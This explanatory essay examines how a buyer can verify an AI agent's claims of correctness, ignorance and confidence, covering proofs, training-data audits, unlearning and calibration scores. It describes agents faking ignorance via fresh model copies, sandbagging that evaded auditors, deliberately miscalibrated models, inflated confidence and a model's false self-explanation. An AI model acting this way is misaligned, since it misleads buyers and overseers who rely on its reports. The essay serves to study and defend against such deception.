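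Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30, it is 6. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier can check this sum and check that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer can never pass. For example, 12 does not divide 30, and no pair of whole numbers gives a sum of 3.

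The team trained a small model, with 6.3 million weights, on numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of correct answers with valid proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. The second method needs no example proofs, but it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so the team applied it after transcript learning. They also tried adding intermediate calculation steps to the example proofs.

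| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not trained to give proofs |
| Example proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Example proofs, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Example proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers has the best average accuracy, but that doesn't help someone who needs to know whether one particular answer is right. About two answers in 1,000 are wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the right ones. The model's accuracy could also be much lower on numbers unlike those in the test. With a proof, any answer the verifier accepts is right, even if the numbers are unusual or someone has replaced the model with one designed to deceive.

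Rejection is much weaker evidence than acceptance. At the rates in the last row, 1,000 questions would yield 960 proven answers, 26 right answers without a valid proof, and 14 wrong answers, so an answer that fails the check is still right about 65% of the time. If the model were trained on example proofs alone, about 385 of its 1,000 answers would be right but unproven. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) suggests having one model solve the problem and another turn the solution into a checkable form without changing the answer.

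The main limitation is that each ability needs its own verifier and, so far, its own trained model. There is a simple test for greatest common divisors, but nobody has a general test for the cause of a payment failure.

### Whether a proof shows understanding

A valid proof does not show that whoever supplied it understands it. When the Lean community certified the Riemann proof, nobody yet understood it, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). Anyone could have downloaded the file and passed it on, and the proof would have been just as valid.

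STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, requires each paper for its 2027 conference to have a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. The organizers give their reasons in *Explaining the New Policies*. They write that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and they worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the presentation, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

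The video is probably a weak certificate of understanding. An author could rehearse an AI-written script, and reviewers don't have to watch the recording and can't interrupt it with questions. Still, the video makes faking more work, which may discourage some people. The same test would be worth less for an AI system, which can produce a fluent explanation with almost no effort. Such an explanation can also be false, as Claude's was when it described how it added 36 and 59.

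Answers to live questions are harder to fake, but philosophers have an old objection to this kind of test. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table. It would pass any question-and-answer test, yet most people would deny that it understands anything.

Under the cryptographic definition, however, a table can count as knowing a secret. Suppose it lists the right response to each of the eleven challenges that B could send after the first message, 9. An extractor can calculate the secret, 7, from two of these responses, so the table qualifies. This makes sense for a secret, because anyone who stole the table could use it to pass as A. But knowledge in this sense is only the possession of information. Likewise, a table of greatest common divisors with their proofs would pass Amit's verifier every time, and that would be enough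 for a buyer who only wants right answers.

The difference matters if B wants A to deal with the next failure too. B can rule out a plain table by choosing questions at random from a range too large to store. Numbers up to 10,000 form only 100 million ordered pairs, which fit easily on a phone, but 20-digit numbers form about 10⁴⁰. A program that keeps answering correctly over that range must have some general method. Amit and colleagues found a sign of such a method in their small models. Each model saw only a limited number of calculation steps in training but could prove more answers than a program restricted to that many steps. If B instead asks the same five questions A's last customer asked, A can pass with a five-entry table.

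## Proving that one does not know something

When A says that it has not seen the highest price B would pay (claim 5), it is claiming ignorance, which is much harder to certify than knowledge. A single answer that gives B's limit to the cent shows that A almost certainly knows it, but a thousand wrong answers don't show that A is ignorant, because A may be answering wrong on purpose.

A short argument seems to rule out any certificate of ignorance:

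1. A system that knows a fact can behave exactly as it would if it did not.
2. B can see only how the system behaves.
3. So B can never see anything that shows ignorance.

People are often bad at the kind of acting that premise 1 describes, and psychologists have built a test on this. They ask someone who claims memory loss a series of questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes its use on defendants who say they have forgotten a crime. Someone who really has forgotten gets about half right, while fakers tend to avoid the right answer and do worse than chance. On 100 questions, a guesser would score 35 or lower less than 0.2% of the time. But the test misses the many fakers who answer at random, as Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*.

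An AI agent can fake ignorance better than a human can. Its harness can pass each question to a fresh copy of the model that lacks the fact and repeat the copy's answer. That is the answer an ignorant agent would have given, so premise 1 is close to true of A.

Premise 2 is easier to deny, because B may also know what A was exposed to. Nearly all certificates of ignorance rely on this kind of knowledge. For example, a teacher who keeps the exam paper in a safe until the morning of the exam does not have to test whether the students have seen it.

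Even the exception cryptographers have found depends on where a secret comes from. In *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding*, Deshpande and Kalai (2018) let a prover generate a puzzle together with a proof that she does not know its solution. Schnorr's protocol gives a simpler example of why it helps to control how the puzzle is made. A picked the exponent 7 and calculated the public value 13 from it. If A had to derive the public value from tomorrow's newspaper headline instead, it would not start with an exponent, and with numbers of realistic size it could not work one out. This approach does not help with claim 5, because B chose the price.

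### Whether A has seen the price

B set its price limit this morning, long after the developer finished training model M, so the limit cannot be in M's weights. It could have reached M only through the context, which includes tool results and notes from memory. B could rely on A's word, on a fresh copy of the model with a logged context, or on a sealed environment.

A's denial alone is weak evidence. A might instead admit that it has seen the price and promise to ignore it, but even a sincere promise is unreliable. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. The models had probably seen the outcomes of some events in training, while the other events happened too late to be included. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the accuracy gap between the two groups of questions. Models trained to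 reason at length had larger remaining gaps, although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. B therefore can't rule out a leak by reading A's reasoning.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports that telling a model to answer as if it did not know something can backfire. The researchers asked models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including those details shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds. When the researchers told it to answer as if it did not know them, the average shift increased to 9.24.

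A fresh copy that never receives the details cannot use them. For the sale, A's operator could start a new copy of model M, log everything that enters its context, and have that copy make the offer. B, or an auditor if the context holds A's own secrets, could then check that the price is not in the log. B has to trust whoever keeps the log, since B needs to know that the log is complete and that this copy made the offer.

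The context can also reveal the price without stating it. Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 write questions to a blind copy of itself. When they had told it to ignore race and gender, about a third of these questions still contained gendered pronouns. Similarly, if A's operator knows that B's limit is $500, the operator might instruct the copy not to accept less than $480, and a search of the log for "500" would find nothing.

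A sealed environment keeps the price out, so B does not have to look for it afterwards. A third party runs the copy on a machine with no network connection, using only inputs that both sides have approved. B must trust the third party, though protected hardware that signs a statement about what it is running could do part of the third party's job. The burden falls mainly on A's side, which has to hand over its prompts and perhaps the model itself.

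Timing can be a less demanding safeguard. Before B decides on its limit, A could send B a commitment to its asking price, a short value that fixes the price without revealing it. A might still have guessed B's limit well, but it could not have used the limit to set its price, because B had not yet chosen it.

### Four meanings of a missing answer

If A does not name B's limit when asked, there are at least four possible explanations:

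- **I do not know.** The fact is in neither the weights nor the context, and A has too little information to derive it.
- **I cannot retrieve it.** The weights hold the fact, but this question does not bring it out. Another wording might.
- **I will not say.** A could answer, but its training or its instructions prevent it.
- **I could work it out.** The fact itself is missing, but A has enough information to infer it.

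If an AI system replies "I don't know", the wording may not show whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it, because a model that developers have trained to withhold something may give the same reply.

Inference is the most awkward case for claim 5. Say the shop's log files show that its system paid a contractor's invoice for $480 automatically but sent one for $520 to a manager. An agent that has read them can put B's limit at around $500. Its claim that it has not seen the price is true, but B gains nothing from it. An auditor could test for this by giving a fresh copy of the agent the same context and asking it to estimate the limit as accurately as it can. If its estimates are much better than those of a copy without the logs, the logs reveal the limit. If they are no better, that is some evidence that A couldn't infer the limit either, though a longer attempt might have succeeded.

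A model can learn a fact during training that its training text never states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained a model further on text that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. No document in that text named the city, so a developer could have truthfully certified that the text did not contain the fact, even though the model had learned it by the end of training.

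### Keeping a fact out of the weights

A fresh context doesn't help if the fact may be in the model's weights. Suppose the shop's supplier contracts leaked onto the public web last year, and B wants to deal only with a model that never learned them.

The most direct method is to filter the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could be misused. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. In one version of the filter, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The stronger version skipped this review and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

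The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they had to rate each answer separately, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. Wrong answers alone are weak evidence of ignorance, so the team also retrained the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The models still resisted this retraining after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. A model that was only hiding its knowledge would probably have recovered much sooner.

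The filter limits only the knowledge stored in the weights. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the context, the filtered models could use it, so an agent with a search tool could look up what its model lacks.

B also didn't watch the training. O'Brien and colleagues report that several leading developers had mentioned filtering training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result, so to B such a statement is another self-report.

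### Proving what a model was trained on

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's statements about what data a model was trained on. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor can rerun short stretches of training to see whether they lead from one saved copy to the next. Rerunning takes a lot of computing, so the auditor also uses a less demanding test, based on the fact that a model fits text it has just seen unusually well. The paper's new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself.

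These tests are good at catching a developer that skipped data it claims to have used. But proving ignorance requires showing that the developer didn't add any undisclosed data. The auditor can't test for text it doesn't know about, and Choi and colleagues concede that the tests would miss a modest addition to a few stretches of training.

A newer system, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random sample of updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it lengthened training by at most 19% on the largest model. The tests replayed 1% of updates. At that rate, a developer that uses the contracts in a single update has a 99% chance of escaping detection, but one that uses them in 300 updates has only about a 5% chance.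 Missing a single update matters less than it seems, because a model usually has to see a fact many times to retain it.

The full guarantee requires the developer to open its training data and methods to the checker. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a scrambled program running on its own machine. The system matches exact text, so it could miss a paraphrase of the contracts. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let the developer keep its data private, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs about a single answer and says that work on them is still at the prototype stage.

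Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even a complete training record cannot formally prove that a document was absent. Each training step changes the model's weights by the average of the changes computed from a small batch of examples. If two examples would raise a weight by 2 and 4, the step raises it by 3, and two other examples that would raise it by 1 and 5 give the same result. A developer could therefore replace a forbidden document in the record with harmless ones that lead to nearly the same model.

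In practice, the forger has to match the change in every weight at once. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that the errors in existing forgeries are far larger than the differences that arise when different hardware repeats a calculation, often by several orders of magnitude. A checker that reruns the step can therefore catch them. Choi and colleagues add another obstacle by making the order of the training data depend on a checksum of the whole dataset, so that removing one document scrambles the order of the rest. The objection still holds mathematically, but no known forgery gets past a careful checker.

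### Removing a fact afterwards

Retraining a large model from scratch to remove a few documents is very expensive, so developers prefer unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to make it forget something. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that a question-and-answer test is enough to reveal any remaining knowledge. But such a test cannot distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that has it but cannot retrieve it.

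Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They retrained the model on some of the supposedly removed facts, then asked it about the others, which nobody could guess from the first group. The model regained 88% of its original accuracy. Since the retraining had not taught it those answers, most of them must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

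Newer methods resist relearning somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most methods alter the dominant patterns in a model's internal representations, which retraining easily restores, and that a method aimed at the weaker patterns holds up better. *BLADE* (2026) introduces another method, but both it and a strong rival did worse after a single pass of retraining on the forgotten data. This result is harder to interpret because the retraining also teaches the facts again. A fair comparison needs a model that never saw the data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that its method resists relearning better than common ones, but not as well as a model retrained from scratch without the data.

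Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can offer auditable evidence only of the procedure it followed. *zkUnlearner* (2025) attempts to provide such evidence in zero knowledge. But if the procedure only hides the contracts, even a perfect proof that the developer followed it will not show B that they are gone.

### Looking for hidden ability

Testers face the same problem with skills. A model that does badly on a test may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, staged a contest to see whether testers could tell the difference (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Two of the five models were sandbagging. After up to 160 person-hours with access to the models' answers and activations, the testers classified only one model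 correctly. They wrongly flagged all three honest models and missed one of the sandbaggers. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten detection methods failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. The paper's own tool, an add-on that makes a model describe behaviors it learned in training, gave only a modest signal. The contest involved few models and a single team of testers, so it doesn't give a general error rate. The sandbaggers were also built by people trying to fool the testers, and a model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

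Retraining was the most useful method here too. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the honest models as well, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training before a test to remove possible sandbagging, since the tester does not need to identify the sandbagging models first.

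## Testing how sure a system says it is

A's second claim is that it is 90% sure of its diagnosis. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. It can be measured only over many claims, so B needs a list of A's past claims with their outcomes, and a way to score the list.

### Two ways to score a record

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes three signs of how confident a language model is: the probabilities it computes for the tokens of its answer, the confidence figure it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly on another. B sees only A's text, so B has to test the stated figure. That test doesn't settle whether the figure reflects anything inside the model.

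Expected calibration error, or ECE, is a common measure. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose A has made 100 diagnoses. It gave 60 of them a confidence of 90%, and 48 of those (80%) were right. It gave the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 24 of those (60%) were right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

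The choice of bins can hide errors. Suppose an agent is right 89% of the time when it says 81%, and 81% of the time when it says 89%, and it uses both figures equally often. With a single bin for 80 to 90%, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With bins narrow enough to separate the two figures, the ECE is 0.08.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false, so lower scores are better. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really believes. Suppose A thinks its diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right:

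- Reporting 90% costs 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33 on average.
- Reporting 60% costs 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 on average.

If the true probability is p and A reports r, A's expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². A can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if A honestly reports p.

But scoring encourages honesty only if the penalty for exaggerating is larger than the gain. Suppose A's operator must pay B $100 times the Brier score of each forecast. If the accurate figure is 60%, saying 90% costs the operator an extra $9 on average. The operator still gains from exaggerating if the higher figure raises the chance of a $100 sale by more than nine percentage points.

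### Calibrated but uninformative

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and tell B almost nothing about which of its judgments to trust. Suppose two agents, C and D, each judge the same 1,000 diagnoses, of which 700 are right. C says 70% every time. D says 95% for 500 of them, of which 475 are right, and 45% for the other 500, of which 225 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. B could act on D's 95% group and have someone recheck the rest, but C gives B no reason to treat any diagnosis differently from another.

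The Brier score does reflect this. C scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. D scores 0.0475 on the first group and 0.2475 on the second, for an average of 0.1475. B should therefore ask for a Brier score as well as an ECE, since an agent can get its ECE close to zero by stating its overall accuracy every time.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid described calibration as a test for weather forecasters. The tester looks at all the days on which the forecaster gave, say, a 30% chance of rain, and checks whether it rained on about 30% of them. Foster and Vohra (2011) survey the work that followed in *Calibration*, starting with their own 1998 proof that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can pass this test in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be.

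The forecaster does this by tracking its record and choosing at random between neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained on 35% of the days when it said 30%, and on 36% of the days when it said 40%. It now picks one of these two forecasts at random. Rain would improve the record for 40% but worsen the record for 30%, and a dry day would do the reverse. If the forecaster picks each forecast with the right probability, the expected harm and benefit cancel out whether or not it rains.

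The forecaster has to randomize. An opponent who controlled the weather and knew each forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be off by at least 50 points.

The proof treats forecasting as a game in which an opponent, called Nature, picks the weather to make the forecaster poorly calibrated. Suppose Nature must first announce its plan, which may include coin tosses. The forecaster can then work out each day's chance of rain from the plan, round it to the nearest value on a fixed list, and end up almost calibrated. The minimax theorem implies that knowing the other side's plan brings no advantage in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both may randomize. So there must be a single randomized strategy that does as well against every plan, even if the forecaster doesn't know which one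 Nature chose.

A stricter tester could check calibration separately on different parts of the record. If the weather repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. It fails on days that follow two dry days, because it always rains then. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out.

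In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration. His theorem covers any test that ends after a fixed number of forecasts and that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster can pass such a test with at least the same guaranteed probability. The proof uses the same game. A forecaster who knew Nature's plan would pass, so a forecaster who doesn't know it can also pass by using a suitable randomized strategy. Keeping the test secret doesn't help by itself, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known tests, and the theorem covers mixtures too.

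This weakens claim 2 less than it might seem to, because A's 90% is about its own answer. An ignorant agent's diagnoses are mostly wrong, so it can stay calibrated only by stating low figures. If an agent's 90% claims keep turning out right nine times in ten, those diagnoses are that accurate, however it chose the figure. But an agent that is right 90% of the time can fake the ability to tell its good diagnoses from its doubtful ones by saying 90% every time, just as C says 70%.

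### Ways around the theorem

Sandroni's theorem assumes that the tester knows nothing about how the events come about, that there is only one forecaster, and that this forecaster has unlimited computing power. B can avoid the problem by changing any of these conditions.

The most practical change is for B to draw the questions at random. Suppose B has a large pool of yes-or-no questions about past failures, and half of the answers are yes. Random draws leave no pattern to exploit, so an agent that can't tell the yes questions from the no questions has an expected Brier score of at least 0.25. Saying 50% every time would keep it calibrated but still score 0.25. If it guessed at random and claimed 90% confidence each time, it would need at least 80 right answers out of 100 to score 0.17 or better, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. An agent that is right 90% of the time and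 says so would score about 0.09.

This works because B knows what score an ignorant agent would get. A Brier score means little without such a baseline, since some events are much easier to predict than others. In a desert where it rains one day in 100, a forecaster who says 1% every day scores 0.0099 without knowing any meteorology. For this reason, Foster and Vohra regard proper scores as a good way to compare two forecasters but not to validate one on its own. For A, a sensible baseline would be a publicly available model that is given the same questions but not the log files.

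B can also test several agents together. In 2008 Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated on the occasions when another forecaster makes a particular forecast. This would expose C, whose claims of 70% turn out right 95% of the time in the cases where D says 95%. The test needs at least one forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that if nobody does, ignorant forecasters can pass comparative tests too, even without coordinating.

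Limits on a forecaster's computing power help the tester because fooling a test can take much more computation than running it. Lance Fortnow and Vohra showed this in 2009 with a test in which the events encode a large number followed by its factors. A forecaster fails if it does not give the correct factors a high probability. The test can check the factors with one multiplication, but an ignorant forecaster would have to find them, and no efficient method for that is known. The result proves only that such a test is possible in principle, since real failures don't come encoded as factoring problems.

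Dekel and Feinberg (2004), in *A True Expert Knows which Question Should be Asked*, suggest letting the expert choose what to predict. The expert names in advance a set of outcomes that is certain to contain the true one but is so narrow that an ignorant person would almost surely miss. The formal test requires an infinite series of events. Olszewski and Sandroni later found that an ignorant forecaster can pass it by randomizing, though modified versions resist this. The practical advice still seems sound. If A predicts that correcting the clock will stop one particular error code within a minute and leave two others unchanged, a correct prediction is much better evidence of A's knowledge than another accurate 70% forecast.

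### Proving calibration without revealing the model

These tests work only if B can see A's record or question A directly. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an owner can prove that a model is calibrated while keeping the model private. The method is a defence against an attack that makes a model seem less sure than it should be.

In their example, a lender wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It trains its model to give low confidence for those people, then sends them through a long review because the model is "uncertain". The model's top answer stays the same, so an accuracy test would not detect the change. An AI agent's owner could use the same trick to avoid unprofitable customers.

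The attack changes the training target for the chosen group. In one experiment, a model sorted photographs of faces into 12 age groups, and the attack targeted white men. For them, the training target gave the right age group a probability of 22% and each of the others about 7%, so the right answer was still the most likely. Overall accuracy hardly changed (56.9% before, 57.0% after), but the ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.173.

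A proof that the model ran correctly would not catch this, because the altered model does produce the low figures. The defence therefore tests calibration:

1. The owner commits to its model, so that it can't switch to another one during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known answers. For each case, the owner gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced a certain set of probabilities, which stay hidden.
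3. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence and keeps hidden totals of the cases, the stated confidence and the right answers in each bin.
4. The owner proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a public threshold in every bin. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The time and communication a proof requires depend heavily on the size of the model. For a small model that predicts whether people will repay loans, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per case on a laptop, so 1,000 cases would take seven minutes. For the face model, the proof would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per case, so 1,000 faces would take almost four days and more than a terabyte. Rabanser and colleagues did not test language models, which are usually far larger.

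The reference cases have to include enough people from the targeted group. When the researchers removed them, the attack became much harder to detect. An audit can also miss the attack if its threshold is too high. In an experiment on predicting income, the attack produced a gap of only 0.092 in the affected bin, so it would pass an audit with a threshold of 0.10. A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, since many models are badly calibrated by accident.

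### Letting the owner do most of the testing

Testing also takes a lot of work when a person has to judge every answer. Suppose A's operator claims that its agent diagnoses 87% of failures correctly, and each test takes an engineer several hours. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how the operator can do most of this work without B having to trust the results.

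The cost depends on a tolerance gap, g. If B wants to accept claims that are off by at most 2 percentage points and reject claims that are off by more than 7, then g is 5 points, or 0.05. In the simplest version:

1. B picks a number of test cases on the order of 1/g², or 400.
2. The operator runs the agent on all of them and reports whether each answer was right.
3. B checks that the average of these reports is close to 87%.
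4. B repeats a number of the tests on the order of 1/g, or 20, chosen at random, and compares the results with the reports.

These figures omit constant factors, which can matter. If the agent's true accuracy is 80%, the operator has to falsify about 20 of the 400 reports to get within 2 points of its claim. Twenty random checks would find at least one false report about 65% of the time, and 60 checks about 96%. Halving the gap still doubles B's work but quadruples the operator's.

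B saves less work when the test cases have to come from real life. Couteau and colleagues prove that B must then collect on the order of 1/g² fresh cases itself, unless the true average is close to 0 or 100%, although it needs to evaluate only about 1/g of them. If a public program can generate the cases, B needs only about 1/g cases in total. The operator can fix the model, take the program's random seed from a later event such as a lottery draw, run its tests once, and let any number of skeptics check them. But the certificate then covers generated failures, which may differ from real ones.

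The two sides may also disagree about whether a diagnosis was right. One of the protocols allows for this if the gap g is more than twice the average disagreement. With an average disagreement of 1% and a gap of 5 points, the operator's work rises from about 400 evaluations to about 1,100, and B's rises from about 20 to 56, again ignoring constant factors.

The method can certify calibration as well as accuracy. To check claims made with about 90% confidence, B needs two averages: the share of all cases in which the agent makes such a claim, and the share in which it makes one and is right. Dividing the second by the first gives the accuracy of those claims. This takes more evaluations when such claims are rare. If the agent says 90% in only a tenth of cases, an error of 5 percentage points within that group changes the overall average by only half a point. The gap then has to be 0.005, which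 requires on the order of 200 evaluations for B and 40,000 for the operator, unless they can draw such cases directly.

### How well current models do

Developers have published little about the calibration of their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures, though their review was not meant to be complete. They note that common training methods make calibration worse, and that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

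Outside tests show large differences between models. In September 2026, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reported results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on questions it answered as an agent. In the standard version of the test, the model stated at least 90% confidence in 123 answers. Its average confidence in these was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. B could correct for this by reading "98%" as "83%", but that would not help B find the wrong answers, because the model gave almost all its answers a figure in the same range. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its figures more widely.

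In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 somewhat older models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts models could not know, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a given day. Each question had four options, so a guesser who always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

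| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Always saying 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, so B would have been better off ignoring their stated confidence on these questions. A model can get a lower Brier score by knowing more answers, so the scores don't measure calibration alone. The benchmark also counted refusals as 25% guesses, and several models refused to quote books for copyright reasons.

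Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. When it first appeared, models answered less than 10% of them correctly and had calibration errors above 80 points. These errors were measured with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. On a version of the leaderboard from after a September 2026 update, the most accurate model scored 54.8% with an error of 39 points, and the second most accurate scored 46.5% with an error of 20. Others near the top had errors of about 50.

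These figures probably make models look worse than they would on ordinary questions, because the organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. Even a calibrated agent would look very overconfident if it were judged only on the answers it gave with 90% confidence and got wrong. The organizers did not use newer models to select the questions, but the same questions may mislead those models too.

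### From a good record to one claim

Suppose B trusts A's record of 1,000 past diagnoses at 90% confidence, of which 900 were right. B still has to decide which of those cases resemble its own. Perhaps 50 of the cases were payment failures, and A got only 30 of these right. Its accuracy was then 60% on payment failures and about 92% on everything else. If B's case is a payment failure, the 60% figure is more relevant, even though A's confidence matched its accuracy overall.

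B could narrow the group further, to payment failures caused by a faulty clock, but it would soon have too few cases to test. With ten past cases, an agent that is right 90% of the time has a 74% chance of getting at least nine right, compared with 38% for an agent that is right 80% of the time and 5% for one that is right 60% of the time. So nine out of ten is good evidence against 60% but weak evidence against 80%. B should also choose the group before seeing the results, because otherwise A's operator could look for a group in which A happened to do well.

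The new question may also differ from all the old ones. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. On other subjects, it tracked how consistently they would give the same answer. Consistency and accuracy often go together, but not when a model keeps making the same mistake. On unfamiliar questions, A could therefore be most confident when it is consistently wrong, and B could not tell this from A's good record elsewhere.

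Small changes to a question can affect whether a model answers it correctly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* on easy questions in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success within a group. Part of that drop is expected, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right about 89% of the time. A buyer who needs several related answers to be right at once should still expect a lower success rate than the single-try figure.

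A record also covers only the model and settings that were tested. On ConfidenceBench, changing only GPT-5's reasoning effort moved its score from 0.141 to 0.117, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than Google's models from the previous generation. The old figures may no longer apply if A's operator has changed the model, prompt or tools since the test, so B needs separate evidence that the tested model is the one now answering.

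Finally, a good record doesn't stop A from exaggerating this time. If A says 90% when it believes 60% and turns out to be wrong, one extra wrong answer among 1,000 lowers its measured accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. A seller could build its reputation on many small jobs and exploit it on a large one. B can discourage this by tying A's payment for this sale to the outcome, with a warranty or a score-based penalty large enough to outweigh what A would gain by overstating its confidence.

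## Whether a model has better access to its own knowledge than an outsider

B can learn from A's track record how often A is right, but A might have further evidence about this particular diagnosis. When model M explained the error code, its activations may have differed depending on whether it was recalling the vendor's manual or guessing. B can't see those activations, but if M could read them and describe them accurately, its self-report would give B information that B couldn't get from any list of past diagnoses.

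Philosophers call this kind of advantage privileged access. A person usually knows she is hungry without observing herself, while everyone else has to infer it from her behaviour. A model has privileged access if it can learn about its own internal state better than an outsider could with the same resources.

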